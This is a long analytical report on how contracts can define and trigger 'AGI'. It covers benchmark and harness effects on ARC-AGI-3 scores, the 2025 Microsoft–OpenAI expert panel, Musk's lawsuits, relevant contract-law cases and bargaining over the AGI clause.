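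Models went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to passing it within months. In the spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% in September. An investor who had promised in the spring to pay once a model scored 85%, expecting that to take years, could have owed the money by the autumn.

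Whether the investor owed it would depend on the software around the model, which AI researchers call a harness. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. A second harness, the provider adapter, uses features designed by the model's maker to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with standard-harness figures from the organisation's December announcement, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

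| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

If the trigger were a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-3, all three models would meet it with the provider adapter and none would with the standard harness. The two setups also rank the models differently.

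Scores also depend on how much reasoning the tester allows. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard harness at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The same model can therefore score anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%, and a company that controlled the test could choose its result. Companies already argue over settings when only their reputation is at stake. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in effect that the official setup had understated GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. Chollet replied, according to The Decoder, that general-purpose settings available to every customer are acceptable but software custom-made for the test is not, a rule that a contract could adopt.

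Outside software also makes it unclear whose system has passed. Claude Opus 5 scored 30%, and NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% with an agent system built around it, though on the public set of games, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. If a licence ended when Anthropic's model reached 85%, Anthropic could claim that the model had done so, and its customer could reply that NVIDIA's system had. The contract should specify whether the trigger applies to the model alone or also to systems anyone builds around it.

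ARC Prize spent between about $17,000 and $50,000 on each run of GPT-6 Astra, a trivial sum beside the contracts at issue, so cost is no obstacle to using the test. But ARC Prize itself does not treat a perfect score as AGI. It said so when it launched the test and again after Astra's result, when it noted that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and closed goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, aimed at tasks that require new ideas. A contract that referred to "the current ARC-AGI test" would therefore refer to a harder test each time models passed the old one. Naming a fixed version avoids that, but the parties then risk choosing a version that turns out to be easy.

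### Money, computing power and dates

Economic triggers use measurements that companies already make. The "sufficient AGI" test in Microsoft's contract was an economic trigger, although it was based on forecast profit rather than profit already earned. Audited sales are harder to dispute, but a company can still bring them forward with discounts or delay them by holding back a product. Aguilera Briones objects that economic value is not a mental ability. A system may replace workers because it is cheap and easy to copy, without matching how they think, and it may match people at things that nobody pays for. This may not matter to an investor who only wants a return, but it is a serious gap in a safety commitment, because a company could use its most capable system internally and earn nothing from it directly.

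A computing trigger depends on how many arithmetic operations go into training a model, and governments have written thresholds of this kind into law. The total is roughly the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the length of the training in seconds. OpenAI said it used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each chip performed a thousand trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in thirty days and about 7.8 × 10²⁶ in ninety. An outsider who knows only the number of chips therefore cannot tell whether the model passed a threshold of 5 × 10²⁶, but the developer can check its own records.

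Computing power is a weak guide to what the finished system can do. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied by more than 80 percentage points without any further training. A company that wanted to stay below a computing threshold could also train several smaller models and have them work together.

A calendar date requires no measurement, which explains its appeal to Microsoft and OpenAI when they replaced the AGI clause in April 2026. Neither company can move the date alone, but both can still plan around it. If a licence covers whatever a lab finishes by the end of 2032, the lab has a reason to delay finishing its best work until 2033. A date can also back up another trigger, so that the rights end when a system passes an agreed test or on a fixed day, whichever comes first. The parties then know the longest they may have to wait, even if the test proves impossible to apply.

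### Judging a definition before signing it

Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher at a university in Mexico, has turned these problems into DAF-AGI, a checklist for rating other people's definitions of AGI rather than proposing a new one. Each definition gets a rating of low, partial or high on five criteria, with no overall score.

1. Could competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the outcome?
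2. Does it require breadth, through a range of tasks that nobody can change after seeing how a system performs?
3. Does it make clear whether the system must act on its own or may wait for instructions?
4. Does it specify the standard of comparison, such as the median adult or an expert in the job?
5. Will the same rule mean the same thing in later years?

The Charter's definition is rated "partial" on all five criteria. For example, it uses human workers as the standard of comparison but does not specify the quality of the work, the supervision allowed, or the cost. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and the ARC-AGI tests have the best ratings, with "high" for testability, breadth and standard of comparison and "partial" for the other two. ARC-AGI is rated "partial" for stability because a score on one version is not comparable with a score on the next.

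A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the result, and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by an interested party to a safety standard written by the company it regulates, but does not treat the author's interest as proof that the definition is wrong. OpenAI wrote the Charter's definition and kept the power to revise it. ARC Prize is more independent, but not wholly so, because it has taken sponsorship from five of the AI labs whose models it may test. It has also appointed a panel of outside academics to audit its verification of scores. The parties to a contract can fairly easily protect themselves from later revisions by copying the definition into the contract.

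Aguilera Briones tested the checklist on a common argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The argument succeeded under performance-based definitions, if the chosen tasks are accepted as broad enough. It failed under the Hendrycks definition, which also uses a well-educated adult as the standard but requires a system to match that person's full range of abilities. It also failed under DeepMind's levels and ARC-AGI, and there was too little evidence to decide under economic definitions. Whether the systems qualified therefore depended on the choice of definition, which people making the argument had usually left unstated.

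One person chose the definitions, did all the scoring and ran the trial, so nobody knows whether a second scorer would agree. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and calls for independent tests. Some of the evidence, which dates from 2024 and 2025, is also out of date. The verdict on ARC-AGI relied on the best entry in the 2025 competition, which solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The 2026 winner solved 91.25%, according to Faisal.

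The criteria suit commitments in which somebody must settle a dispute. Aguilera Briones notes that it can be reasonable to accept false alarms from a trigger meant to prompt protective action. An early trigger in a safety pledge may lead to some months of unneeded caution, whereas in a licence it takes away rights that the other party paid for. A company that makes both kinds of commitment should probably define AGI differently in each.

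### Whether the strongest models of late 2026 qualify

The date in Microsoft's current licence is years away, and a trigger based on computing would depend on the threshold the drafter chose. Whether ARC-AGI-3 gives a yes or a no depends on the harness. A trigger that describes an ability requires evidence about work, and two sources from November 2026 provide some of it.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and METR found it doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. If that trend continued,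 models would reach a contract trigger of one working month, or roughly 167 hours, in about nine and a half months, around September 2027. A 50% success rate may be too low for a contract trigger, because an employer would be unlikely to say that someone who fails at half of their assignments outperforms the staff.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated from its own research that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

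In one of these results, models succeeded half the time at tasks of up to 27 hours, but in the other they failed more than half the time at tasks of two to four hours. The most likely explanation is the kind of task. METR's tasks have answers that a tester can check, while everyday research involves unclear goals and other people's code. The two results also came from different methods and may have covered different models. A company could cite the first figure to claim AGI or the second to deny it, so a contract that uses task length needs to specify where the tasks come from.

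Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, is the most prominent person to say that AGI has arrived. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached it, but left users to judge, Fried reported. A good deal of evidence supports him. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels, and ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. Faisal mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Supporters can also say that critics keep making the standard stricter. As Aguilera Briones presents their case, a machine that can do most of an educated person's paid work should count as AGI even if it lacks humanlike memory.

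That argument depends on the system doing most of that work, and nobody has shown that it does. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) calls Astra "Proto-AGI" partly for this reason, and says that the public evidence does not show open-ended invention or reliable ability across the full range of real life. OpenAI did not report a result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the model's ARC-AGI-3 results. Such a result would have been directly relevant to the Charter's definition.

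The sceptics have the better case under the wording of the 2019 contract. A finding of AGI would need evidence across most paid work, much of which is physical, and the available evidence comes mostly from software, mathematics and puzzles. Even if the definition is read to cover only computer work, the failure of OpenAI's agents at more than half of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks counts against such a finding. Their success rate on these tasks doubled in seven months, however, so the answer could soon change.

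Reporters at the launch asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). A year earlier, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board could have affected the company's contract with Microsoft.

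## Choosing who declares that AGI has arrived

A contract that depends on AGI has to appoint someone to decide when AGI has arrived, and a definition as loose as the one in Microsoft's 2019 contract leaves that person a lot of freedom.

### Five possible deciders

| Decider | Knowledge of the system | Financial interest | Speed | Secrecy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's board | The best access, if staff keep it informed | High | Days or weeks | Nothing has to leave the company | Usually only a lawsuit |
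| Both parties jointly | Good, if the developer shares its results | High on both sides, in opposite directions | Fast if they agree, endless if they do not | Stays between the two | None, only deadlock |
| An outside panel | Depends on the access the contract gives it | Low, if members have no other ties | Weeks or months | Members can sign confidentiality terms | Narrow, unless the contract adds one |
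| A court | Comes from the parties' witnesses | None | Often years | Mostly public | To a higher court |
| A public authority | Depends on its legal powers and staff | None directly, though it has political interests | Months or longer | Varies with disclosure laws | Usually to a court |

A board's financial interest can lead it to declare AGI too early or to avoid declaring it. Microsoft had reason to fear an early declaration, but Musk thought OpenAI's board would never declare AGI. In his *Complaint* against OpenAI, Musk (2024) alleged that Altman and Microsoft had picked the directors who joined after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. He argued that the new board would "have every reason to delay ever making a finding" of AGI, because the finding would take OpenAI's newest technology away from Microsoft. Musk owns a competing AI company, and no court ever tested this allegation.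 Still, it points to a gap in the arrangement, since the board had the power to declare AGI but no reported duty to look for it.

Requiring a joint decision gives a veto to whichever party prefers things as they are. Suppose a lab pays an investor $300 million a month until both agree that AGI has arrived. The investor can collect another $300 million for each month it delays agreement by asking for more tests. Joint decisions work better as a first step, with a deadline after which someone else decides.

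A judge has no stake in the answer but starts out knowing nothing about the system, and learns about it mainly from experts the two sides choose and pay. Federal courts also decide only live disputes, so the parties cannot ask in advance whether a model they are planning would count as AGI.

A public authority could have the power to demand evidence, but two companies cannot by contract require it to decide whether AGI has arrived. If their licence ends when a government agency certifies AGI, and no law requires the agency to certify anything, the licence may never end. An authority can instead influence who makes the decision inside the company, while leaving the decision to them. The California Attorney General (2025) signed an agreement with OpenAI that places the company's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how it develops and releases models, under the nonprofit rather than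 the business.

An outside panel is meant to combine a court's independence with the technical knowledge of the developer's own staff. In 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to use one.

### The expert panel of October 2025

Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft jointly announced on 28 October (OpenAI, 2025), an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

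| Question | What the companies published |
|---|---|
| Who starts the process? | OpenAI, by declaring AGI |
| Who sits on the panel? | No names or number of members |
| Who selects them? | Nothing, beyond the word "independent" |
| What criteria do they apply? | Nothing about criteria or tests |
| How do they vote? | Nothing |
| Which models and data can they see? | Nothing |
| How long do they have? | No deadline for a decision |
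| Can either company appeal? | Nothing |

The announcement also refers to three different moments. Microsoft's exclusive rights last "until" AGI. Any AGI that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology is subject to limits on computing power until AGI is "declared". The revenue share continues until the panel "verifies" it. If the panel took nine months to verify a declaration, the computing limits would end nine months before the revenue share. The announcement does not make clear when Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, though the contract may be more exact.

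The companies gave no separate argument for the panel. They listed it among changes meant to let each of them "independently continue advancing innovation and growth". TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* argued more fully that OpenAI could previously have locked Microsoft out almost at will and now needed outsiders to agree. The article added that some outside checking should reassure the public, although it was "not quite real accountability". The first point is a good one, because a threat to declare AGI is weaker in a negotiation if a panel might refuse to confirm it. But TechRadar went too far in saying that AGI is now a formal, technical milestone, since the announcement doesn't define AGI.

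The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* criticised the lack of public standards and independent oversight, which still left the decision to the companies with the most at stake. It noted that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and that Nadella had dismissed claims to have reached it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* added that a joint podcast had shown that the two men did not share a definition of AGI or a timeline for it. OpenAI had written in March 2025 that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. A panel that must answer yes or no has to choose a point in that series, and the companies published nothing to indicate which one.

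The contract may have contained detailed rules that were never published, since companies normally keep commercial contracts private. Some of this criticism assumes that no such rules existed. In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. The panel therefore probably gave Microsoft real protection. It gave the public much less, because nobody outside the two companies could check its members or methods, and it had no reported power to act if OpenAI stayed silent. The companies dropped the AGI terms in April 2026, before OpenAI had given the panel any declaration to verify.

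### What contract law adds

Many large American companies choose New York or Delaware law for their contracts, and courts in both states have dealt with problems similar to those an AGI term raises. Coverage of the Microsoft contract does not report which law governed it, so the cases below show how judges reason but may not have applied to it.

A court will not enforce a term if it cannot work out what the parties agreed. In *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher* (1981), a shop's lease allowed the tenant to renew at a rent "to be agreed upon". New York's highest court refused to enforce the renewal because the lease gave neither a rent nor a method for setting one. In *Cobble Hill Nursing Home v. Henry & Warren Corp.* (1989), the same court enforced an option to buy a nursing home at a price that the state health department would set. The judges considered it a last resort to strike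 down a term for being too indefinite.

An AGI clause that names a decider is more like the nursing home option than the lease, but less so if the decider has no standard to apply. The health department had laws and regulations to follow when it set the price, whereas a panel told only to "verify AGI" would have to make up its own test.

If the decider is one of the parties, the law can limit its freedom to decide. In *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), New York's highest court held that a party with discretion under a contract must not use it arbitrarily or irrationally. The company that ran the SAT, an American college entrance exam, had reserved the right to cancel scores it thought invalid. Brian Dalton's score rose by 410 points between two sittings, and the company suspected that someone else had taken the second test for him. Dalton sent in evidence that he had been there,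 which the company did not properly consider. The court required the company to consider that evidence in good faith, but did not order it to release his score.

Microsoft might have won a similar order if OpenAI's board had declared AGI carelessly. The board could then have studied the evidence and declared AGI again.

Delaware's courts are reluctant to use good faith to limit a right that a contract grants in plain words. In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), the consulting firm Booz Allen bought back the shares of two retired officers shortly before it sold a large part of its business, so they missed the gain from the sale. A divided Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the firm because the contract allowed the buyback at that time. By that reasoning, a board with an express right to choose its moment might safely declare AGI the week before a large payment fell due. The board's position would be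 weaker if the contract required it to determine a fact, since Booz Allen's buyback did not depend on any such judgement. A drafter who wants a court to look closely at the board's decision should require the board to act reasonably and give written reasons, and should avoid the words "in its sole discretion", which make close review less likely.

A panel can consist of arbitrators or of experts, and the law treats the two differently. Arbitrators, like judges, hear both sides, interpret the contract and make an award that a court will enforce. An expert usually answers one factual question from specialist knowledge, and the contract can make the answer binding. The difference mattered in *Chicago Bridge & Iron v. Westinghouse* (2017). Westinghouse bought a nuclear construction business and then claimed more than $2 billion through a price-adjustment procedure in which an independent auditor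 was to act as an expert, not an arbitrator. The Delaware Supreme Court confined the auditor to a narrow set of adjustments, which excluded most of the claim.

An expert can judge whether a system does better than the typical accountant. But whether "most economically valuable work" includes nursing is a question about what the contract means, and a judge could well end up deciding it even if the contract appoints an expert panel. Arbitrators could answer both questions. Parties who prefer experts should therefore settle as many questions of meaning as they can in the definition.

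Arbitration leaves very little room for appeal. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an award for reasons such as corruption, evident bias or arbitrators exceeding their powers, but not for an ordinary mistake. The parties in *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008) had agreed that a court could also correct errors of law, but the US Supreme Court held that the Act did not allow them to add grounds for review. Companies that want a second opinion on a finding of AGI would do better to provide for a second panel. The October 2025 announcement used the words "expert" and "verified", which suggests an expert determination rather than arbitration, though a court would look at how the contract itself describes the experts' job.

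### Musk's request for a ruling

In his first complaint against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco's Superior Court on 29 February 2024, Musk asked the court to declare that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, a model that OpenAI was reportedly developing. He sought these rulings, among other remedies, because he said OpenAI had broken a founding agreement to develop AGI for humanity's benefit and to share its technology openly.

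Musk's evidence was that GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate school entrance test. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The quotation was awkward for Microsoft, but the word "incomplete" weakened Musk's argument, and passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's work. GPT-4 scored 27% on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues later proposed.

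A more basic difficulty with the complaint was that Musk stated in it that the licence left OpenAI's board to determine when the company had attained AGI. To grant his request, a judge would have had to take that decision away from the board or find that the board had abused its power by not making one. Musk was also not a party to the licence, and because he had not sued Microsoft, it would not have been in court to defend its rights, which were at stake.

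OpenAI called the lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent", Fortune (2024) reported in March. Musk withdrew it without giving a reason on 11 June, the day before a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it (Reuters, in Malay Mail's *Elon Musk withdraws lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2024). He withdrew it "without prejudice", so he could sue again (Bloomberg Law, *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, 2024).

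Musk sued again on 5 August, this time in federal court. The fifteenth count of the new complaint, reproduced in legalpdf's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), asked the judge to declare Microsoft's licence void or, if it was valid, to rule that GPT-4, GPT-4T, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other next-generation models were AGI. According to the count, OpenAI denied that any of them was.

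The case grew to 26 claims. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused an early injunction but offered a fast trial on the core claims, with the rest on hold. The trial, in spring 2026, was about whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and whether Microsoft had helped (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

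The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), so they decided nothing about AGI. The claims they would otherwise have considered were about a charity's money and purpose. Goldman gives the time limit as three years, which reaches back to August 2021 when counted from the federal filing. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the limit could not have ruled out a complaint about that model's status.

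Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". The judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury had substantial evidence for its finding on when the time limit ran out, which was a question of fact. Even a successful appeal would be unlikely to produce a ruling on AGI, because Microsoft's licence has not depended on AGI since April 2026 and federal courts generally decline to answer questions that no longer affect anybody's rights.

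The verdict came more than two years after Musk first asked for a ruling. A company that had to wait that long to learn whether it could sell a model would probably settle on whatever terms it could get.

### Terms for a workable panel

A panel could be much faster than this, but only if the contract covers the ways the panel can fail. The periods in the table are examples.

| Term | Failure it prevents |
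|---|---|
| Either party may refer a system to the panel, up to twice a year | A developer that gains from silence never declares AGI, or one party swamps the panel with requests |
| Each party appoints one member, and those two choose the third. An outside body fills any seat still empty after 30 days | One party controls the panel, or blocks it by refusing to appoint anyone |
| Members hold no shares in either party and take no other work from them, during their service or for two years afterwards | Members hope for a reward from one side |
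| The contract fixes the tasks, the human comparison group and the test settings | The panel has to invent a standard, which the losing party then attacks |
| The panel tests the developer's strongest internal model, with the tools its own staff use | The developer submits a weaker version, or holds back effort |
| Members work at a secure site and publish only the result | The developer withholds evidence to protect its trade secrets |
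| The panel decides within 90 days, and the contract states what happens if it does not | The party that benefits from delay drags out the process |
| A neutral third party holds any disputed payments from the day of referral | One side collects money while the panel deliberates |
| The contract calls the members experts or arbitrators, and states who interprets its terms | The parties go to court over what the panel may decide |
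| A second panel can review the finding for bias or a departure from the agreed method, within 60 days | A flawed finding stands, or the loser spends years in court |
| Every right that depends on AGI changes on the date of the final decision | Some rights change on declaration and others on verification |

At $300 million a month, a 90-day decision and a 60-day review would tie up about $1.5 billion with the neutral third party. Neither side could spend that money, so neither would gain much from delay.

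The voting rule determines which party bears the risk of a mistake. Suppose three panel members judge a system independently, each with an 80% chance of being right. If two votes are enough to declare AGI, the panel will miss a true AGI 10.4% of the time and wrongly accept a lesser system equally often. If all three must agree, wrong acceptances fall to 0.8%, but misses rise to 48.8%. Unanimity therefore suits a licensee that would lose its rights once AGI is declared. For a safety pledge, where a false alarm does less harm than a miss, the drafter might let a single vote be enough, which would reduce misses to 0.8% but raise wrong acceptances to 48.8%. Members who study the same test results will tend to make the same mistakes, so an actual panel would gain less from its extra members than in this example.

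## Bargaining before the event, and why the clause was dropped

An AGI clause can influence a partnership for years without anyone declaring AGI. If one company can badly damage its partner by declaring AGI, the partner has reason to offer concessions to have the clause removed. How much it will concede depends on how likely a declaration is to succeed.

### What an unused threat is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's board declares AGI and the finding stands. Microsoft loses $100 billion because it has to rebuild its products without OpenAI's newest technology. OpenAI gains only $60 billion by selling that technology elsewhere, because some of Microsoft's customers go to Google instead. Declaring AGI also costs OpenAI $15 billion whether or not the finding stands, since it has to fight a lawsuit while its main supplier of computing turns hostile.

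If the finding has a probability p of standing, OpenAI can expect to gain p × $60 billion − $15 billion by declaring AGI. That is more than zero only if p is above 25%. Below that level the threat is not credible, because OpenAI could expect to lose money by carrying it out. At 30%, OpenAI can expect to gain $3 billion and Microsoft can expect to lose $30 billion. If Microsoft pays OpenAI any sum between $3 billion and $30 billion to delete the clause, both can expect to be better off than if OpenAI declared AGI.

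| Chance that the finding stands | OpenAI's expected gain from declaring | Microsoft's expected loss | Payments that would suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$3 billion | $20 billion | None, because the threat is empty |
| 30% | $3 billion | $30 billion | $3 billion to $30 billion |
| 50% | $15 billion | $50 billion | $15 billion to $50 billion |

The relevant probability, p, is the chance that the board's finding of AGI survives a challenge, not the chance that the system really is AGI. Under the contract in force until October 2025, Microsoft's only reported remedy was to sue, so p was roughly the chance that a judge would let the finding stand. If adding a panel lowers p from 30% to 20%, OpenAI's threat is no longer credible, even though its technology and the definition of AGI have not changed.

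The two companies may also disagree about p, the chance that OpenAI's finding would stand. If OpenAI puts p at 60%, it will want at least $21 billion to give up the clause. If Microsoft puts it at 20%, it will pay no more than $20 billion. They then cannot agree on a price, even though a declaration would leave them worse off in total whichever of them was right.

OpenAI's bargaining position also improves as its models do. If p rises from 30% to 50%, the least it should accept rises from $3 billion to $15 billion, so it has reason to turn down early offers unless it needs something from Microsoft soon. In 2025 it needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise its business. Suppose that consent is worth $20 billion to OpenAI and Microsoft loses nothing by giving it. OpenAI should then be willing to give up a threat worth $3 billion in exchange for the consent alone, and Microsoft would avoid an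 expected loss of $30 billion without paying any cash.

### The dispute of 2025

According to GeekWire, Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", and the 2022 email about IBM shows that this worry dated back at least to that year. He had also publicly mocked the idea of a company declaring its own AGI milestone. In June 2025 the companies told Reuters in a joint statement that talks were continuing and that they hoped to build together "for years to come". None of these documents and public statements shows OpenAI threatening to declare AGI.

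The evidence about the threat comes from unnamed sources. The Information reported that Microsoft wanted the clause removed and that OpenAI had refused. According to The Decoder's summary, Microsoft also wanted to keep its rights to OpenAI's technology after the contract expired in 2030, while OpenAI wanted to pay Microsoft less than the existing 20% of its revenue. Microsoft was withholding its approval of the restructuring and threatening to let the talks stall. A stall would have preserved Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's revenue and profits and spoiled OpenAI's plans to go public.

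In *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, Landymore relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. That declaration would have been weak under the 2019 definition. In the invented economy of 100 workers used earlier to test that definition, software accounts for 15% of jobs and about 28% of wages, well short of "most" by either measure. Still, Microsoft would have needed months or years in court to prove this, and meanwhile its customers would have wondered whether Copilot was about to lose its best models.

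OpenAI had a second threat, since it was reportedly considering an antitrust complaint against Microsoft. But it was running out of time, and Landymore says it could lose $20 billion in funding if the restructuring failed. Investors would have received shares in return for that money, so the figure isn't a direct measure of OpenAI's loss, but OpenAI was spending more than it earned and could not easily do without the funding.

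The fight also affected what OpenAI published, if WIRED's report from the same month is right. OpenAI had an unpublished internal paper that sorted general AI ability into five levels, and some of WIRED's sources thought it could complicate a later declaration of AGI. OpenAI called the levels an early attempt at terminology and said the document was not a scientific paper. If OpenAI had placed its models at the second level in the spring and then declared AGI in the autumn, Microsoft's lawyers would have quoted the paper to the judge. On the invented numbers, a document that lowered the chance of success from 30% to 20% would have made the threat worthless. However, OpenAI may have thought the paper wasn't good enough to publish, and no public document settles the question.

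The Decoder reported that the companies discussed a compromise that would have replaced AGI with artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. This would have kept a trigger in the contract but made it much harder to reach before the contract expired. Nadella's preferred test, 10% annual growth in the world economy, would have had a similar effect. However good OpenAI's product was, its board could not have met that test until businesses all over the world had put the technology to use.

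These reports fit the invented example fairly well. Microsoft tried to get rid of the clause, OpenAI wanted something in return for giving it up, and the two chief executives disagreed about how close AGI was. The example is less good at explaining why Microsoft took the threat seriously. Few outsiders in mid-2025 thought that existing models outperformed people at most paid work, so the chance of a finding of AGI being upheld may have been below 25%, in which case Microsoft could have ignored the threat. It probably took the clause seriously because the contract had five years left to run and the threat might become credible by 2028.

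### The October 2025 settlement

The agreement of 28 October removed Microsoft's largest risk, that a declaration of AGI could cut it off from OpenAI's next system. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the two companies did not describe. In return, Microsoft supported the restructuring it had been blocking. It took a stake of about 27% in the new company.

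Three parts of the bargain still depended on AGI. Microsoft's licence and the sale of OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use a model, would both remain exclusive until AGI. OpenAI would also owe Microsoft a share of its revenue until the expert panel verified AGI, though it could spread the payments over a longer period.

The third was Microsoft's right to OpenAI's research methods, which would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The companies defined these as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, and included models that OpenAI intended only for research or for its own staff. They excluded a model's architecture, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the code for running and adjusting it, and Microsoft kept its rights to those regardless.

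Suppose OpenAI trains a model in 2028 with a new technique and sells it to the public, and the panel then verifies AGI. Microsoft can still run the model, because it has the weights and the code. But it loses its right to learn the technique, so it may be unable to make the next model itself. It also loses its claim to any stronger model that OpenAI keeps for internal use. This second loss matters more as labs hold back their best systems. OpenAI can also choose to keep a model from Microsoft by never releasing it, because an unreleased model counts as a research model.

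Rights to research methods were hard to enforce even before a finding of AGI, because a company can hand over files under a contract without the explanation needed to use them. The Decoder reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, had complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations to share technology. Microsoft's teams struggled to understand how OpenAI got its models to reason in steps.

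Microsoft could now pursue AGI itself. The companies described the computing limits on models it built with OpenAI's technology as "significantly larger" than the computing power then used to train leading models, but did not publish them. Suleyman later said Microsoft was "sort of set free" by the October contract (Dellinger, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*). This is one of the few on-record statements about what Microsoft valued in the deal, and it supports earlier anonymous reports that the old contract had held back Microsoft's own research.

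OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it match any rival's offer to supply OpenAI with computing. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, sell API access to American national security agencies through any cloud, and publish the weights of some models. Microsoft's rights did not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware.

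Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft appeared to have won significant concessions, and this seems right for the AGI terms. Microsoft gained access to models built after AGI, an extension of its rights from 2030 to 2032, and the freedom to compete. In return, OpenAI got the consent it needed. This is roughly the trade in the invented example.

The settlement gave OpenAI a new reason to seek a finding of AGI, which would end its revenue share with Microsoft. If OpenAI had sales of $150 billion in 2029, for instance, it would owe Microsoft 20%, or $30 billion, for that year, but verification at the end of 2028 would save it the whole sum. Microsoft had removed the risk to its products but would still lose a large income once AGI was verified, and the panel protected it from losing that income too early.

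### From "unchanged" to a new contract in two months

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that OpenAI's new funding and partnership with Amazon had not changed the relationship between the two companies (OpenAI, 2026). They said that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and that the revenue share, the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. They added that the revenue share had always covered OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies.

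The statement also limited what Amazon could host. Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which keep nothing from one request to the next. Azure would have to handle even the stateless requests to OpenAI models that came from customers of the Amazon partnership. Each new partnership would have required a similar division of products, and the restriction would have ended whenever AGI arrived.

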